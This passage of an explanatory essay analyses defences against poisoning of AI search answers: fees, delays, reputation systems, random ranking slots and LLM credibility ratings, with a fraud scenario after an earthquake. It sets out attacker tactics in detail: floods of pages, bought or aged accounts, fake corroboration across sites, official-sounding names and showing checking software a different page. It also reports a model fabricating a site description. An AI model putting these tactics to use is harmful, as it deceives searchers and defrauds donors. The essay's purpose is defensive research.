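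Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be if every message required one. They estimated that if a spammer bought his own computers, each machine would have to be limited to 2,000 messages a day to make most spam unprofitable. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, each would have to be limited to 250 messages a day to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate email.

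They compared these limits with one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

| | Spammer's own machines | A million hijacked machines |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43.2 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Honest senders over the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest senders over the hourly limit | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures matter because many people turned on their computers only shortly before sending mail, while a spammer's machines could run all day. The 0.62% figure also allows for legitimate senders whose computers are four times slower than a spammer's. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every message could not deter spammers without stopping too many legitimate senders. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the method unusable.

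Proof of work is even less suited to stopping targeted poisoning than to stopping spam. A spammer has to solve a puzzle for every recipient, and Laurie and Clayton estimated that only about 0.003% of messages led to a sale, whereas a single false document can reach everyone who asks the question. With the harder puzzle, five documents would take the dealer 29 minutes on one computer. A flood of 20,000 documents would take 80 days, but an attacker with 80 hijacked machines could finish in a day.

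### Charging only newcomers

Adam Back, who invented the hashcash puzzle, objected that a scheme could require proof of work for first contact only. Laurie replied that this might change the calculations but would add many complications (Laurie, 2004, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*).

*When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposes requiring more computation from new email senders. It cites the security company CipherTrust, which found that about 30% of email came from internet addresses it had not seen before, and that more than 95% of that email was malicious. A new sender must solve a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 messages. If none of them is spam, later messages need only a ten-second puzzle. Any message that the system identifies as spam brings back the hard puzzle for the next 14.

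In the simulation, spammers needed an average of 349 seconds of computing per message and legitimate senders needed 52, with 1% of legitimate messages wrongly identified as spam. Those errors alone would bring the legitimate average to about 55 seconds, so the 52-second figure seems to exclude a new sender's first 14 messages, which take 82 minutes of computing in total. A person who sends ten messages a year would not qualify for the shorter computing time in the first year.

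A spammer who keeps sending spam keeps paying the higher price, but the dealer can stop after publishing 14 accurate documents about bolts and then one false document about his seal. At $1 each, the accurate documents cost him $14, plus the computing time.

### Do higher fees deter attackers?

Domain registration provides some evidence on the monetary cost of an attack. *INFERMAL* (2025), a study funded by ICANN, which coordinates domain names, looked at why phishers prefer some registrars and domain endings to others. ICANN (2025) says the study covered more than 29,000 domains, half of them malicious, and 73 features of the services that sold them.

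The size of the price effect is unclear. The study's abstract associates each dollar off the registration fee with 49% more malicious domains, but the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, by the same researchers, gives 6.6% for each dollar off the price and 49% for each dollar of discount. If the association held over a larger change, raising the price by $10 would roughly halve malicious registrations at 6.6% per dollar, or cut them by 98% at 49%.

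Both figures may overstate the effect of a fee, because attackers can often switch from an expensive registrar to a cheaper one, which they couldn't do if every registrar charged more. In the study, free extras such as web hosting were also associated with 88% more phishing. This fits the equation, since free hosting lowers h.

Phishers need a constant supply of domains because defenders block them quickly. The dealer might need only five, so a price rise that makes phishing unprofitable might not deter him. Existing prices do not prevent abuse. Rose and Aaron (2026) report in a letter to ICANN that bad actors may have registered close to 16.8 million domains in 2025, 20% of all those created.

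### Rivals who can retaliate

If the dealer's competitors can also manipulate answers, he has to consider how they will respond. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two sellers of identical goods who each decide in every period whether to attack. The market is worth 1 per period, and the sellers share it equally if neither attacks.

An attack succeeds with probability p and costs a share k of the market's value. A seller whose attack succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both sellers succeed, they share a market worth a fraction β of its original value, because users lose trust in the answers. Each seller values the next period's profit at δ times the current period's.

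A seller who attacks an honest rival gains p/2 − k on average in that period. In the model's main version, the rival then attacks in every later period, and so does the first seller. The threat keeps both honest if

δ ≥ (p − 2k) / (p + (1 − β)p²)

For example, with p = 0.5, β = 0.4 and k = 0.1, they stay honest if δ is at least 0.46. If attacks are free, δ has to be at least 0.77.

If an attack's cost as a share of the market's value per period (k) is at least half its chance of success (p), even a seller who ignores the future has no reason to attack. Hu cites an earlier study in which attacks through outside web pages succeeded at most about 25% of the time. At that rate, an attack in a market worth $10,000 per period would have to cost at least $1,250 to deter every seller. Another team that Hu cites spent about $15 to $450 on computing for its experiments.

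Hu also finds that if the attacker pays k = 0.1 only once, rather than repeatedly, the required δ rises from 0.46 to 0.67, so restraint is harder to maintain. An entry fee for each account is closer to a one-time payment, while a charge for each document recurs. One-time payments work best against impatient attackers, because patient ones treat them as an investment.

In the model, making attacks less successful can encourage them. Suppose δ = 0.6, β = 0.4 and k = 0.04. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, both sellers do better by staying honest, because attacking each other would ruin the market. If a defence lowers the success rate to 55%, mutual attacks do less damage and attacking becomes worthwhile. The defence has to lower the rate below about 26% before the sellers do better by staying honest again.

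Hu calls a related case a "futile defense region". A defence that caps an attack's success rate at 70% changes nothing if the attacker can choose the attack's strength and would choose a 55% success rate anyway. Very weak attacks can also remain profitable if they cost almost nothing. An entry fee helps because the attacker has to pay it even for a weak attack.

These results depend on rivals who watch each other and can retaliate. Hu assumes that each seller sees what the other did, but acknowledges that real sellers see only signs such as rankings and citations. The retired engineer would not retaliate with false pages of his own. Against him, the dealer gains p/2 − k every time, and any reduction in p makes the attack less attractive. An operator defending against a dealer like this one need not worry about the paradox, though an operator in a market full of aggressive sellers might have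 to.

When sellers differ, restraint lasts only if the seller most tempted to attack holds back. That may be the seller with the cheapest attack, the highest success rate or the least patience. An operator who estimates costs from an average attacker will therefore overestimate how well a fee works.

### State budgets, reused accounts and resale

The comparison of m·C with V assumes that the attacker wants a profit. A government that wants a false story in AI answers may have no sales and may accept a cost that would ruin the dealer. At $609 per question, the most expensive case in the comparison, targeting 1,000 questions would cost $609,000. A delay or ceiling can still obstruct such an attacker, but a small fee probably cannot.

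Market prices may not reflect a government's costs either. Anton Dek, one of the Cambridge index's creators, says state actors are hard to see because they often use their own closed infrastructure, though he suspects they outsource some of the work to smaller vendors.

Reuse lowers the cost for any attacker. If the dealer uses each account for r questions, the cost per surviving source for one question becomes

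C = ((e + h·t)/r + c) / (1 − q)

If the dealer reuses the same five accounts for 50 questions, each question costs him $6.70, including the $10 entry fee. That is less than the $7 he would pay without a fee if he used the accounts only once. Charging $10 per document would remove this saving, because he would have to pay for every question, but it would cost an honest source that publishes often much more than the entry fee does. Reuse also carries a risk, because if the operator catches an account on one question, the dealer loses it for the other 49.

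The Fudan vendor's accounts showed this kind of reuse. Phone numbers can also be reused. According to Dek, one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so vendors recover its cost by selling verification codes for the popular ones and profit from the rest.

An attacker can avoid the 90-day wait by buying accounts that are old enough. A vendor can open accounts continuously and sell them once they reach that age. These accounts cost more than new ones, but the premium should be small if accounts are cheap to keep and the operator rarely catches idle ones.

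Resale also weakens rules that require accounts to have a verified identity or an audience. DomainTools found a Chinese-language shop that advertises TikTok accounts with 1,000 followers and others that have passed real-name verification. A platform that checks the person who opens an account may never learn who bought it. An attacker can also sell any accounts that survive the attack, which lowers its cost by whatever the next buyer pays.

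## Letting honest new sources through

The rules that hinder the parts dealer also burden honest newcomers. An overlap filter discards relevant documents, an ageing rule delays the retired engineer's page, a cap on new sources lets a flood of others crowd it out, and an entry fee makes him pay to publish it. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that an online community can't entirely avoid such burdens if people can change identities for free.

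### Why newcomers pay dues

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs each period. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cooperates, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each period, newcomers replace a share α of the members. Everyone can look up how each identity has behaved, but a member who takes a new identity looks exactly like a real newcomer.

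When identities are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone, including strangers, except those who cheated in the previous period, and the threat of punishment keeps people honest. If people can freely create new identities, a cheater can avoid punishment by returning under a new name. The members could all agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one vandal or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

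A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway, and a cheat who changes names is treated as a newcomer again. If members stay for ten periods on average (α = 0.1), established members must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time to make changing names unprofitable.

The average gain per period then falls from 1 to

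1 − α/(2 − α)

The loss is 5% when α is 0.1 and 14% when α is 0.25. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Starting newcomers at low stakes is less efficient, because established members then gain nothing from what the newcomers give up.

The formula gives an average, but some newcomers lose more than others. A publisher who stays for years can make up his early losses, while the engineer publishes once and may get little back. The model also leaves out the harm to readers, such as the pump owners who need the engineer's page during a 30-day delay.

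### Fees and permanent pseudonyms

A community can charge newcomers an entry fee instead of treating them badly. If it shares the fees among its members, people who leave early don't get their fees back, and others may stay just to collect payments. If it keeps the fees, some honest people can't afford to join.

Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with an example in which wealthy members feel only 1% of a fee that poorer members feel in full. With α at 0.1, the fee would have to be about 111 points to stop wealthy members from cheating and rejoining. Honest membership is worth only about 10 points, so poorer people would stay away.

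They prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. A trusted intermediary checks each person's real identity and certifies one pseudonym for that person in each arena, such as a group of related forums. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members can trust the holder from the start, because he can't return under a second certified name, and they treat anyone without a certificate with suspicion.

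If a search engine used these identifiers, the engineer would not need to wait, and the dealer would need forty people to certify forty accounts. But he could still publish one lie under his own identifier, which may be enough to change an answer. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be reluctant to let others use their real identities, but the trade in accounts that have passed real-name checks suggests some people are willing.

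Tracking a source's reputation across only a few sites lets an exposed liar start again elsewhere, but tracking it across the whole web connects what a patient writes on a support forum with everything else he publishes.

### Entrenchment and random places

Ranking by popularity also delays new pages, because people mostly click on the top results, and the resulting visits and links keep those pages at the top. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, call this entrenchment. In the pattern they take from the logs of the search engine AltaVista, the first result receives about 32 times as many visits as the tenth. They also cite a simulation in which a good page took over 60 times as long to rise when people relied heavily on a popularity-based search engine as when they only browsed.

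They propose giving some places to unseen pages at random:

1. Put every matching page that no monitored user has visited into a pool, and shuffle the pool.
2. Rank the other pages by popularity, and keep the first k − 1 in place.
3. Fill each later place from the pool with probability r, and otherwise with the next ranked page.

They recommend setting r to 0.1, which makes about one result in ten an untested page, and k to 1 or 2. Setting k to 2 protects the top result. In their simulations, these settings usually raised the average quality of the pages people visited, but made little difference where pages already received so many visits that users found the good ones without help.

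The researchers also ran a 45-day test in which 962 volunteers could rate jokes and quotations. One group saw the items ranked strictly by popularity. The other saw a popularity ranking with all unseen items inserted from 21st place down. Over the last 15 days, the share of votes that called an item funny was about 60% higher in the second group.

The result supports giving new items a chance, but the test did not use the recommended settings. It also used jokes, which readers can judge at once, unlike a claim about a pump seal.

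A flood of bad pages could take over the random places. Pandey and colleagues' simulations do not test this, because they replace each page that disappears with one of equal quality. If 100 honest new pages and 9,900 of the dealer's match a query, his pages take 99% of the random places. The setting r also does not limit how many results come from the pool. With k at 1, three or more of the first ten results come from it 7% of the time.

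The operator could fix the number of random places and fill each one by drawing a group of related sources, then choosing a page from that group. If the dealer's pages form one group and each honest page forms its own, the dealer's share falls to about 1%. But this depends on detecting that the dealer's pages belong together.

Filling places at random is riskier in AI search because the language model reads every passage it receives. With five places, r = 0.1 and k = 1, 41% of answers will use at least one randomly chosen new passage.

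### Earlier admission for some material

An operator can also admit a new source early for a particular reason, most clearly breaking news. An attacker can exploit this exception by waiting for a real event, when many people are searching and few reliable pages exist, or by publishing a flood of pages to make an invented event look real. The number of new pages should therefore not trigger the exception. Reports from established sources are a safer trigger, though they may come late. The exception should cover only searches about the event, and it should expire.

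An established source can vouch for a new one by linking to it or naming it. The dealer might buy this support, or earn it with a useful page and then add a false one. The support should therefore cover only the page the established source has seen. The operator can also limit how many newcomers each source may support, and lower a source's standing if a newcomer it supported proves dishonest. That penalty will make honest sources cautious, so a trade magazine may refuse to support an engineer it doesn't know.

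Corroboration admits a claim when independent sources agree on it, but language models are easily misled about whether sources agree. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about fictional subjects, attributing each fact to a fictional source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse these preferences. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

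An attacker could therefore repeat a claim across several sites or give one site an official-sounding name. The agencies in the test did not exist, so the names alone influenced the models. The attacker could also copy an honest witness's reports until their two sites seem to confirm each other, then add a false report. An operator can require that at least one of the agreeing sources be established, but this delays news that only local residents have.

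As a more cautious option, an AI search service could list a new source as a link but withhold its text from the model that writes the answer. Telling the model not to rely on the page would be weaker, because the model would still read the claim. Withholding the text does not protect users from a page that steals passwords or money, because the harm comes from opening the link.

### Ratings of unfamiliar sites

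An operator might ask a language model whether an unfamiliar site is credible, but this can go wrong. In one example from *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low because it had no information about the site's record. The rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check also rates the site low, so the answer was correct, but the same reasoning would give a low rating to any honest new site.

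Gemma 3 rated the same site medium and described it as an established charity with public accounts and a four-star rating. The researchers say Gemma made up this description. Llama gave witneygazette.com, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates high, only a medium rating, noting its narrow local scope. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also cite an audit of nine models in which larger ones tended to refuse to rate lesser-known sources and smaller ones made more errors. A refusal is useful if the operator records the site as "unknown" instead of "low". Loth and colleagues advise treating a domain missing from their list of unreliable sites as unknown rather than reliable. A lack of fact-checks is weak evidence that a site is reliable, since only 67 of the 2,672 domains on their list had any in Google's database.

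Judging a site's articles may work better than judging its name. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested this on 60 domains, 20 each of low, medium and high credibility. All of the articles and half of the domains were newer than Llama 3.3. When GPT-5.5 rated the domains from its own knowledge, it was correct about 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

The researchers' system compared each article with search results, looked for propaganda and bias, and gave recent articles more weight. It rated 55 of the 60 domains correctly (92%) without seeing their names. Part of its advantage may come from its final step, which was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other domains.

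The system needs several articles from a domain to work well. In the main test, it made no errors on domains with at least eight articles. But it rated Fox News high based on one accurate article, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet low. The engineer's single page would give it too little evidence. The dealer could publish eight accurate articles before his false one. The system might also rate an eyewitness low, because search results cannot confirm a fact that nobody else has reported.

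Well-known names, by contrast, have an advantage. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed an image-reading model the same articles under different newspaper names and asked whether each was a credible news source. The model's probability of answering yes rather than no ranged from over 99% for The New York Times to about 1% for the National Enquirer. The answer should depend partly on the name, but the model tended to trust a respected name even when the article contained warning signs. A logo without the name also affected the rating, so an impostor could benefit from copying one.

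### An eyewitness and a fraudulent relief fund

Suppose an earthquake damages a town at six in the morning. By seven, a resident has launched a site with photographs of blocked streets and a cracked bridge. In the same hour, a fraudster launches a site for a fake relief fund, with copied safety advice and a donation form. Both domains are new, and no other site links to either.

| Rule | Eyewitness site | Fraudulent relief site |
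|---|---|---|
| 30-day delay | Hidden until its news is out of date | Hidden while most people are donating |
| Freshness exception for every page | Shown | Shown |
| Freshness exception that excludes requests for money | Shown | Hidden while it has a donation form |
| Support from an established source | Shown once a newspaper links to it | Shown if the fraudster buys or tricks his way to a link |
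| Link shown, text kept out of the answer | People can look at the photographs | People can open the form and pay |

The operator can justify a stricter rule for donation pages by comparing benefits and harms. Let p be the probability that a new page is honest, b the benefit of showing an honest page and h the harm from showing a dishonest one. Showing the page is worthwhile on average if

p > h / (b + h)

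If a false road report does twice as much harm as a true one does good, p has to be above 67%. If a false donation page does 50 times as much harm as an honest one does good, p has to be above 98%.

Established news outlets report the earthquake, so the search service starts admitting new pages about it, except those containing requests for money. When someone asks whether the bridge is open, the service responds that it has no confirmed information and links to the resident's photographs, with a note that the site is new.

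At ten o'clock, the regional newspaper links to the photographs, and the road authority inspects the bridge and closes it. The service can now answer that the bridge is closed, citing the authority. The resident's page had been useful for the previous three hours, although it never determined the answer.

Meanwhile, the fraudster removes his donation form to qualify for the exception and launches three more sites that praise the fund. The new sites don't count as corroboration, but his own page may now appear as a link. In the afternoon he puts the form back. If the crawler visits only once a day, the link could lead people to the form for hours before the service removes the link. Checking the page whenever someone opens the link would catch the change sooner, unless the fraudster shows the checking software a different page.

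When people ask where to donate, the service names only charities that established sources recommend. This keeps out the invented fund, but it also keeps out a real relief group that residents formed that morning, until the town council or a known charity vouches for it.
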